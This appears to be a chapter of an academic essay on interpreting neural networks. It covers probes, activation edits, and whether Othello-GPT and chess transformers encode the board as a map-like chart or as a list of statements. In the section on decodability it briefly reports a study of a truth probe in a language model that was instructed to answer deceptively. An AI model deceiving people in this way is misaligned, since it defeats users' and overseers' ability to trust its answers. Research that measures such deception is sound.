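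Both formats pass the test of editing one element alone, so that test mainly helps to rule out formats in which all the elements are entangled. The test of dependent relations can mislead, because a network with a list could compute the new relations in its later layers and give the same answers as one with a plan. To help distinguish the two, researchers can check whether the relations are already correct in the edited vector or become correct only after further computation.

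The question about later computation best distinguishes the plan from the list. We can average the vector for Bo in chair 1 and the vector for Bo in chair 3, with everyone else in the same place. On the plan, the average puts Bo at (0.5, 0.5), which is closest to chair 2. On the list, the average gives a weight of one half to "Bo sits in chair 1", one half to "Bo sits in chair 3" and zero to "Bo sits in chair 2". If the later layers use the layout, they should treat Bo as sitting roughly in chair 2. If they treat Bo as sitting in chair 1 or chair 3, they probably don't use the layout.

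Tests of fillers and roles should use combinations that are rare or absent in the network's training data. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left out some filler-role pairs when they fitted their codes, and found that the codes still worked on those pairs. This is some evidence for reusable roles and fillers, though formats other than sentences, such as seating charts, have them too. The experiments used sequences of six numbers and simple subject-verb-object sentences, so they didn't test nesting.

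A system's limits are also evidence of its format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss Camp's work on baboons, which keep track of a complicated ranking of individuals and families. When one animal's rank changes, its relations to all the others seem to change with it. Camp suggests that baboons use something like a tree diagram. If they had a format as powerful as language, it would be puzzling that they didn't use it for much else.

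### When the probe does the work

A probe can produce a map from a network that contains only a list. To estimate Bo's x-coordinate from the twenty-four numbers, it needs only the sum

x_1s_1 + x_2s_2 + … + x_6s_6,

where s_j is the number for "Bo sits in chair j" and x_j is that chair's x-coordinate. Plotting the results would give a perfect plan of the table, but the plan would come from the probe's weights. One remedy is to fit the probe on five chairs and test it on the sixth. If the network has the plan, the probe should place the sixth chair correctly. If it has the list, the probe has had no chance to learn the weight it needs.

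A probe may also memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict the tags, which they could do only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted the idea to geography by shuffling the target values and comparing a probe's errors on the real and shuffled data.

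The probe may also find something real but different from what the experimenter intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies mostly on the identity of the word. A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes in some other way, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

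A network may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random ones. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some activations in networks that count objects in images changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

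### Edits that take the network somewhere new

Interventions give better evidence of what a network uses, but they can produce activation vectors that never occur when it runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the normal vectors for some category fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produce vectors that diverge from the normal ones.

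Some departures do no harm, because moving the vector in that direction doesn't affect later layers. Others can activate normally inactive pathways, which may produce the output the experimenter predicted. The result then seems to confirm a hypothesis about a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues describe a training method that keeps edited vectors closer to normal ones, but they offer it only as a first step.

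This matters especially for format, because a format's outer constraints depend partly on which combinations of values normally occur. An edit that ignores those constraints may break the structure it was supposed to test. If Bo's relations to the other guests don't change after an edit, the network may have no map, or the edit may have damaged it. The averaging test has the same weakness, since no guest ever sits at (0.5, 0.5). It therefore helps to try several kinds of edit and check how far each moves the vector from normal ones.

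### Who reads the map?

In *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, Guest and Martin raise an objection to cognitive maps in neuroscience that applies just as well to maps in language models, even those that pass probes and controls. The title alludes to the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake among its ingredients, even a small one. If we explain how an animal finds its way by saying that it has a map in its head, it seems that something in the head must be able to read the map, and that ability is much of what we wanted to explain. Guest and Martin argue that the scientist, not the animal, makes and reads the map, by correlating recordings with features of the environment. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall also correlate with the weather, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather.

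Interventions offer a reply, because they can identify a part of the system that uses the representation. Suppose Bo sits in chair 2, next to Ann. If an experimenter edits the vector to put Bo in chair 3, and the network then outputs Cy as Bo's neighbour, some later layer has responded to Bo's new position. That layer only does arithmetic, so we don't have to explain how it understands a map. The brick seems to have no part that uses a representation in this way.

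But this shows only that the network uses Bo's position. A network with the list could give the same answer if its later layers had separately learned which chairs are next to each other. In that case, only the scientist would be using the layout. A full answer to the objection must show that the later layers use the relations among the codes. Some philosophers require something close to this before they call a structure a representation at all. Guest and Martin leave room for map-like representations on roughly these terms, since they ask for an account of the vehicles and the computations performed on them. They would also want to know how the map formed, which editing a finished network can't show.

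## What do networks trained on board games encode about the board?

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. On each turn, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and then flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. A player who cannot do this misses a turn. When neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

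A transcript of a game lists only the squares on which the players put discs, so a reader has to work out the colours of the discs on the board. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, this traps the white disc on D5, which turns black. If White replies at C6, the disc on D5 is now on a diagonal between two white discs, so it turns white again. The transcript reads "C5, C6" and doesn't show that the disc on D5 has changed colour twice.

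In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on such lists. Their network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill (the four in the middle are full from the start). Nothing in its input indicates that C5 is next to C6, or that there is a board at all. It learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random. Li and colleagues trained a second copy on a much smaller set of human championship games.

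In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games and used simple prompts to test whether the networks tracked the pieces. Li and colleagues built on this work by looking for a representation of the board in the activations themselves.

On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorising games. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, from the training data, the error rate on games the network could not have seen was still only 0.02%. Its lower-ranked predictions are less reliable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during a game, reaching 7.1% by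 the 58th move.

### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Their linear probes did better than that, but were still wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. Linear probes on a network with random weights were wrong on at least 26.7%, so training the network seemed to have made little difference to how well linear probes could classify the squares.

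They then tried non-linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer. At the seventh layer of Othello-GPT, these were wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to the random network, so the probe alone could not explain the low error. On the copy trained on human games, the error was 9.4% at best. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear.

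To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activations. They chose a position and a square, such as one with a white disc, and changed the activation vector in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They didn't change the transcript. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because later layers also use information from before the edit and can undo it. In one example, a disc flipped at one layer returned to its old colour at the next.

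If the edited board had ten legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counts as two errors. On 1,000 positions from legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit, or roughly one wrong move in every seventeen positions. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the same altered boards. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without.

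The unreachable positions are the stronger test, because the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow them. The results also make it less likely that the edits just activated a pathway the network doesn't normally use. An edit that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves of one specific board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares.

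In the short game above, a disc's label can change in one set while staying the same in the other. After Black plays C5, it is White's turn, so the black disc on D4 counts as "yours". After White plays C6, it is Black's turn, and the same disc counts as "mine", although it is still black. White's move also flips the disc on D5 from black to white, but that disc counts as "yours" both before and after the move.

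This explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *mt* = 1 and white when *mt* = −1. Now suppose the network encodes *m* and *t* separately. A linear probe for colour needs weights *a*, *b* and *k* that make

*am* + *bt* + *k*

positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black if *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1, so *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive, and adding them gives 2*k* > 0. A disc is white if *m* and *t* have opposite signs, and the same addition gives 2*k* < 0. No weights can satisfy both conditions. But a probe with a hidden layer can learn to multiply *m* by *t*, so the non-linearity that Li and colleagues found was probably in the translation between the network's categories and their own.

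In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how well one could guess the board from a record of who put a disc on each square and when, ignoring all flips. Such guesses are right for about 80% of squares, whether the labels are black and white or "mine" and "yours". This is more accurate than the linear probe for black and white, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips, whereas the score for "mine" and "yours" is.

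| Way of predicting each square | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of that square at that move (Nanda and colleagues) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Who placed each disc, ignoring flips (Garg) | Either set | 80–81% |
| Linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe (Nanda and colleagues) | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

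Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) replicated the result in a network they trained themselves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, they report 99.5% accuracy with the new labels and about 75% with the old ones.

The network's categories suit its task well. If we swap the colours of all the discs and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. A network that only has to predict legal moves can therefore use the same weights for both players, provided it records which discs belong to the current player. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the attention layers that draw only on the current player's moves, and others that draw only on the opponent's. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) decode the board with probes built on the tensor product code. They call the player-relative view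 "egocentric".

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can easily project their preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher who probes for distance would call this representation non-linear, but one who probes for the squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, would call it linear. The same problem arises for any claim about a representation's format. The first linear probes failed mostly because researchers were probing for the wrong categories, though the failure looked like a discovery about how the network encodes the board.

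The new labels also made edits much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp.

This edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found directions that mark which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting one of these, as if the disc had not flipped, reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information affects the predictions too, though this edit left more errors than the other two.

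### Where the network uses the board

Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted move, although probes could read the board there almost perfectly. The network had apparently finished using this information to choose a move by then.

The smallest networks had a single layer. A linear probe could read about nine squares in ten from these single-layer networks, and even the smallest of them played legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing the encoded board didn't change their predictions in the expected way. A network with four layers did respond to the edits.

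Even in the full-sized network, Nanda and colleagues found positions from about the middle of the game onwards where the legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. These positions became more common towards the end. They suggest that the network has simpler ways of finding moves when few squares are empty, which raises the question of whether it relies on a collection of separate rules. However, the network still uses its representation of the board late in the game. Edits to that representation after move 30 left an average of 0.11 errors, against 1.99 without them.

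### Chess

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and researchers had much less success with the copy trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the cause was too few human Othello games, rather than networks learning a board only from artificial data, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess.

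These networks read a game one character at a time. A move such as "Nf3" gives the piece and its destination but not its starting square, so the network has to work out which knight moved. A linear probe had to choose among thirteen possibilities for each square (six kinds of piece for each player, or nothing). It was right 99.6% of the time on a 16-layer network, 99.1% on an 8-layer one and about 75% on networks with random weights. Karvonen again labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" rather than "white" and "black". Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, note that linear probes for white and black pieces failed in chess as they had in Othello.

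Karvonen tested whether the networks used their encoding of the board by deleting from it a piece they were about to move. For example, if the network was about to move the pawn on c2, he subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from its activations and left the transcript unchanged. In 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger network's moves after the edit were legal on a board without the deleted piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were legal on that board, mostly because the network moved the missing piece. In one example, however, deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's reading.

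The chess networks also encode the players' skill, which isn't part of the board. A probe on the activations classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, against about 70% for random networks. Skill is probably encoded because strong and weak players tend to make different moves. When Karvonen shifted the larger network's activations towards high skill, the network won 43.2% of games that began with twenty random moves, compared with 16.7% without the shift. A single direction for skill isn't a map or a sentence, and neither is the neuron that tracks favourable reviews.

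In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied poker, where players can't see each other's cards. They trained a transformer on more than two million simulated hands. A non-linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe with about 80%. Another probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulations. This evidence is weaker than that from board games, because Kamel and colleagues report no edits. Their probes also worked best in the earliest layers, as one would expect if the probes were computing the hand's rank from the cards themselves.

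### Other language models

Othello-GPT is a very small network with one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven models: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Training the models on ordinary text first didn't help much. With only 20,000 random games to learn from, six of the seven did worse if they had been trained on text first.

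Yuan and Søgaard were dissatisfied with probes, partly because a probe for each square doesn't show how a network arranges its information overall, so they compared the models with each other instead. For several pairs, they fitted a linear mapping from one model's activation vectors to the other's and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the other model's. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%.

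They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board, but it seems weaker. Two models might also match each other well if they recorded only which squares the players had used, not who owned them. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions between 24% and 38% of the time. The study's more useful result is that very different transformers can learn to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

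### The same moves, different boards

In ordinary Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so it is hard to tell whether a network records the board or an elaborate summary of the moves. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the two in *MetaOthello* by inventing new rules. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a player who traps a line of discs flips only the two at its ends. If Black traps three white discs in a row, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. The list of moves may be the same in both games up to this point and for several moves afterwards.

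Chawla and colleagues trained one network on an equal mix of unlabelled ordinary and NoMidFlip games, then fitted linear "mine, yours, empty" probes for each game. The two sets of probes pointed in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Editing the network's representation of a board with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, which suggests that the network used largely the same board representation for both games.

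The two boards differ more on squares that were more likely to hold different discs under the two sets of rules. By the last layer, this likelihood explained 95% of the variation in how similar a square's directions were for the two games. The directions for "empty" were almost identical, since no rule in either game empties a square. Chawla and colleagues also found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that determines which rules the network applies. They steered these components on transcripts that fitted both games and measured the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one of them. The share of that probability on moves for ordinary Othello rose from 48% to 68% when they steered one way and fell to 1% when they steered the other.

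A more drastic variant, DelFlank, has a different starting position, removes trapped discs from the board, and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. When moves are chosen at random, a list of more than about twelve moves that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, a probe at the fifth layer still read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy, but accuracy for the DelFlank board fell to 67%. The network seems to encode a board less accurately when the moves are very unlikely to come from that game. When Chawla and colleagues steered the second layer towards DelFlank, accuracy for that board rose to 77%.

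In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. In a network trained on both vocabularies, the probe directions for the two had a similarity of only 0.03. Rotating the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted in the same way. When they gave the network a game in the ordinary vocabulary and rotated its activations partway through, it made the right predictions in the scrambled vocabulary. The network's record of the board therefore depends very little on which tokens name the squares. These findings come from small networks, each trained only once, but they make it hard to argue that the probes detect only a summary of the moves.

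### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

The Othello network has a world model by the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A linear probe recovers nearly the whole board from the network's activations, and the board also passes their tests for ruling out trivial cases. An equally simple function of the moves, a linear readout of who placed each disc, does much worse, getting only about 80% of squares right in Garg's analysis. The network only predicts a move, so the board is not already in the output. When researchers edit a square in the activations, the predicted moves change to those that are legal on the edited board. Chess networks have also passed the most important of these tests, with a linear probe and with edits. Networks with more than one layer, trained on enough games, can therefore hold information about the board in a form that a weighted sum can read, and they use it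 to predict moves.

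## Is the encoded board a map or a list of statements?

The linear probes for Othello-GPT supply three directions for each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. Each direction corresponds to a short statement, such as "C5 is mine" or "F2 is empty". On the simplest reading, the network adds up the directions for the 64 statements that are true of the current board. The resulting activation vector can be described as a list of statements in numerical form, but also as a diagram, since a diagram of the board also puts one of three things on every square. The encoding is a diagram rather than a list if the codes for different squares are related in a way that reflects where the squares are.

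### The case for a list

Several results fit the list reading. Nanda and colleagues could change a single square in the encoded board by adding its direction to the activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025) then checked whether the network keeps a spare copy of each square's state. A probe that chooses among three labels needs only two directions per square, because only the differences between the three scores matter. A probe was right 99.4% of the time before the researchers removed these two directions from the activations, and a newly trained probe was right 33% of the time afterwards, no better than random guessing. So each square has a single linear record, in a small and identifiable part of the vector.

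The network also changes single entries during a game. Cao and colleagues compared each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. The probe's odds that the disc was "mine" rather than "yours" differed between the two moves by a factor of about a million.

The network's activation vectors have 512 dimensions, which is plenty for a list that uses two directions for each of the 64 squares, or 128 in total. Zhang and McCoy object to treating every pairing of a position with its content as a separate item, partly because language would need far too many items (one for every word in every grammatical slot). This isn't a problem for a board with three possible states per square, which needs only 192. They also object that separate items leave out how the pairings are related, and this does apply to the board. "C5 is mine"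 shares a colour with "C6 is mine" and a square with "C5 is empty", but 192 unrelated directions would reflect neither fact.

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warned that researchers could easily mistake a structured code for a "bag of features". If a network combines a concept with different positions, researchers looking for meaningful directions may find a separate "echo" of the concept for each position. The 64 directions for "mine" could be such echoes. Wattenberg and Viégas hoped for a principled way to factor such directions into their parts, and two years later they and Andrew Lee tried to do this with Othello-GPT.

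### How a tensor product stores a board

The code they used, the tensor product representation, goes back to Paul Smolensky's work of 1990. As with the guests and chairs, it adds up products of role vectors and filler vectors. The roles are now the squares, with a vector r_s for each square s, and the fillers are the colours (including "empty"), with a vector f_c for each colour c:

B = Σ_s r_s f_c(s)ᵀ.

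Here c(s) is the colour on square s. Each product is a small table of numbers, and B is the sum of these tables. To ask whether square s has colour c, one computes the score

r_sᵀ B f_c

and picks the colour with the highest score.

A board of three squares in a row is enough to show how this works. Let the first number in a colour vector be 1 for a disc and −1 for no disc, and let the second be 1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for neither:

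f_mine = (1, 1),  f_yours = (1, −1),  f_empty = (−1, 0).

Suppose square 1 is mine, square 2 is yours and square 3 is empty. The table B then depends on which vectors stand for the squares:

| Row of B | Orthogonal square vectors: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | Overlapping square vectors: (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

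With orthogonal vectors, B is just a list of the colours in order. Reading square 2 picks out the second row, and the scores are 0 for "mine", 2 for "yours" and −1 for "empty". Nothing in the code reflects that square 2 lies between the other two. Swapping the vectors for squares 2 and 3 would give an equally good code.

The overlapping vectors also encode the layout. The vectors for neighbouring squares have a cosine similarity of 0.73, while those for the two end squares have a similarity of only 0.2. The point halfway between the vectors for squares 1 and 3 is (1, 1, 1), which is more similar to the vector for square 2 (0.94) than to either of those two vectors (0.77). With orthogonal vectors, the halfway point would have a similarity of 0 to the vector for square 2.

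Because the squares' vectors overlap, each row of B now blends a square with its neighbours. Square 3 is empty, but reading it with its own vector gives a score of 3 for "yours" and 0 for "empty", because the disc on square 2 contributes to the result. Reading with (¼, −½, ¾) instead cancels the neighbours' contributions and returns exactly f_empty. Both codes therefore hold the same information, and a linear probe would do perfectly on either.

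### The probe on Othello-GPT

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a probe of this form on Othello-GPT. The probe learns the square vectors, the colour vectors and a linear map M that turns an activation vector into the table B. With 52 numbers for each square vector and 2 for each colour vector, it classified 99% of squares correctly, matching ordinary linear probes. Cao and colleagues later fitted a probe of the same size and got 99.20%, compared with 99.37% for linear probes on the same data.

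The colour vectors resemble those in the three-square example. One axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". A single number per colour was not enough for high accuracy.

The probe is also smaller than the linear ones. The linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304 parameters, and the tensor product probe has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582.

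Most of this saving comes from removing redundancy from the linear probes, which use three directions per square when two are enough. Dropping the third would by itself reduce the probes to 65,536 parameters, so the tensor product structure accounts for only about a fifth of the reduction.

Lee and colleagues checked whether any method of compression would have worked as well. They cut the linear probes down to their largest components until they had about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, and accuracy fell to 85%. The cut-down probes needed one and a half times as many parameters to get back to 99%. The comparison favors the tensor product probe a little, because it was trained at its reduced size. The difference is also smaller if we count the directions each probe reads from the activations, with 104 for the tensor product probe and 120 for the compressed linear ones.

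To edit a square, Lee and colleagues changed its colour in B,

ΔB = r_s (f_new − f_old)ᵀ,

and converted this change back into a change to the activation vector. On 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the edited board almost perfectly. This remained true when they changed several squares at once by adding the edits together. They tried ten strengths for each edit in every position, so each edit had several chances to succeed. Edits with the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, which means that these experiments confirm that the network uses the colours but don't favour either format.

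### Does the probe only re-describe the linear ones?

Multiplying out the trained probe gives one direction for each square and colour, and we can compare these with the 192 directions from the linear probes. When the square vectors had 64 numbers each, the two sets matched almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues explain that this match doesn't show any structure in the linear probes. With 64 numbers, every square can have its own axis, so the probe can store the 64 linear probes one by one.

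The same goes for a variant with separate vectors for rows and columns, which scores C5 by combining a vector for row C, a vector for column 5 and a colour vector. Its eight numbers for each of the eight rows and eight columns are enough to represent every square separately, even though it sounds much more like a map. One could assign the 64 squares to the 64 row-column combinations at random and lose nothing. The row vectors that Lee and colleagues obtained were nearly orthogonal, so they carried no information about which rows are adjacent.

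The angles between square vectors are also hard to interpret, because we can stretch or skew all the vectors and have M undo the change, leaving every score the same. In the three-square example, a suitable M could turn the right-hand table into the left-hand one, so the same activation vector would fit both a code with layout and a code without it. Cao and colleagues saw this effect with colour vectors. When they retrained their probe from a different random start, an angle between colour vectors went from 131° to 105° with no change in accuracy.

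These objections apply only partly to the compressed probe. Sixty-four vectors of 52 numbers each can't all be independent, so some squares have to overlap, and skewing the vectors can't undo that. Which squares overlap can therefore matter. When Lee and colleagues plotted the compressed square vectors in three dimensions, they found a saddle-shaped surface on which one curve follows the rows in order and another follows the columns.

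### Where the layout comes from

The first hint of such a layout came in an appendix to Li and colleagues' original study. They plotted their probe vectors for the 64 squares, joined the neighbours with lines and saw a rough grid. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that we wouldn't expect a conventional program's encoding of the board to share the board's geometry. But Li and colleagues also found a jumbled version of the grid in a network with random weights. They suggested that the shape might reflect correlations between neighbouring squares, which exist in the games whether or not a network has learned anything.

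Lee and colleagues therefore compared their compressed probe with two others. They trained one on artificial boards whose squares had independently random colours, to see what the probe's form would produce by itself. They trained the other on real Othello boards, but replaced the network's activations with artificial ones. To make these, they assigned a random vector to every pairing of a square with a colour, then added up the 64 vectors whose pairings were true of each board. The second control is the most useful for the question of format because it is a list of statements by construction, with no layout in the encoding.

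For each pair of squares, they then asked how well one could predict the similarity of the two vectors from the number of rows and columns between the squares:

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on its own data | Variation in similarity explained by row and column gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 99% | 54% |
| Real boards, random vector for each statement | 99% | 24% |
| Randomly coloured boards | 99% | 3% |

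The 3% is about what chance would give, since sorting 2,016 random numbers into 63 groups also explains about 3% of their variation. The 24% comes from the way discs tend to be arranged in real games. So a probe can find a good deal of layout in a code that is only a list, and anyone who saw the saddle without this control could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. But the probe on Othello-GPT had the same form and could skew its vectors just as much, and it found more than twice as much layout.

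Similarly, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a given square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Othello players trap discs along these lines, so the layout may have as much to do with which squares share a line as with distance.

The layout also doesn't seem to depend on the names of the squares. Chawla and colleagues found that the probe directions for ordinary and scrambled names match closely after a rotation, which preserves all the angles between directions. But part of the match could come from the contrast between "mine" and "yours" on each square, which has nothing to do with where the squares are.

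*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a stronger result with a different kind of probe. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of nine possible values of an unknown average, from 300 to 700. Probes for nearby values were similar, and each probe worked fairly well for neighbouring values and less well for more distant ones. The researchers concluded that the probes formed one coherent field rather than a collection of unrelated classifiers. The Othello board can't have quite this structure, because neighbouring squares often hold different discs, and a probe for C5 that responded to the disc on C6 would make mistakes. Limiting this overlap helps a network track the board accurately, so a partial layout is about the most we should expect.

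### Applying the tests of format

None of these researchers set out to test the board against the philosophers' criteria, so the verdicts here are inferences from their results.

The markers are discrete. When Lee and colleagues plotted the table B for a sample position, the squares fell into clusters for the three colours, apart from the four central squares, which can never be empty. This rules out a picture-like format in which everything blends together, but it doesn't show whether the board is encoded as a map or a list of statements, because seating charts and sentences both have discrete parts.

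The board code is also limited to expressing that a certain colour is at a certain square. This counts against reading it as a set of sentences. According to Camp, sentences typically use one operation to join almost any items, but the board code cannot express that the disc on C5 threatens the disc on C6, or that one player expects the other to take a corner. The directions for newly flipped discs are limited in the same way, since they also attach a property to a square. Tensor products could be extended to store structures inside other structures, but the board code doesn't require this. If the encoded board is a list, it is a list in the way that a table of train times is, and it gives no support to a language of thought.

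The code has no obvious way to express "or" between squares. Suppose the network knew only that exactly one of the discs on squares a and b was mine. It could try to represent this by averaging the two boards that fit, which gives

½(r_a + r_b)(f_mine + f_yours)ᵀ

for the two squares. But the average of the board on which both discs are mine and the board on which neither is comes to exactly the same thing. The average only records that both squares hold discs and that either disc could be anyone's. To keep the two cases apart, the network would need something beyond a sum over squares. Nor is there any sign of a general "not". These gaps fit a map, but they are weak evidence, because the moves in ordinary Othello settle the whole board and the network never needs to be undecided. The network that Chawla and colleagues trained on two sets of rules would be a better place to look, since the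 same moves can leave it with two possible boards.

According to what Rescorla calls the Absence Intuition, a missing marker on a map signifies that the thing is absent, whereas a missing sentence usually signifies nothing. Othello-GPT has a direction for "empty" at every square that players can fill, and Nanda and colleagues could erase a disc by adding that direction. This explicit signal for absence looks more like an entry in a list. But they also found that attention in the first layer identifies which squares the players have used and writes a corresponding "played" direction into the residual stream. On average, this direction has a cosine similarity of −0.862 with the "empty" direction for the same square, so the two are nearly opposites. A probe distinguished empty squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy just before this step and 98.9% just after it.

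The network, then, seems to mark the squares where someone has played and leave the empty ones unmarked. A diagram of the board does the same, but this isn't decisive, because a guest list that everyone knows is complete also shows who isn't invited by leaving out their names.

Camp's favourite test is to move one item and see whether its relations to the others change with it. This test barely applies to Othello, because discs appear and change colour but never move, and the relations among the squares are the same in every game. The network could therefore keep the layout entirely in its weights and record only the colours in its activations. Chess would suit the test better, since an experimenter could move a knight in the activations and check which pieces it then attacks.

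### A chart with discrete markers

The best argument for a list is that it explains nearly all the experiments with the fewest assumptions. Each square has its own record, experimenters can edit the squares separately, and a tensor product probe reaches the same 99% accuracy on an artificial list. A list is also compatible with the finding that some neurons in later layers respond to particular patterns of discs along a line, because the network could have learned separately which squares make up each line, without relying on any similarity between the squares' codes.

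The best argument for a map is the layout of the codes. The network had enough space to give every square an unrelated code, but the codes reflect the arrangement of the board more than we would expect from the statistics of the games alone. The narrow range of what the code can express and its treatment of empty squares also support a map.

The encoded board seems most like a chart with discrete markers, such as the seating chart. It has 64 fixed places, a small set of markers and one way of combining them. Camp counts such charts as compositional without counting them as sentences. They also don't need smooth variation or a perfect likeness to what they represent, so the comparison can hold even though row and column gaps leave nearly half of the variation in similarity unexplained.

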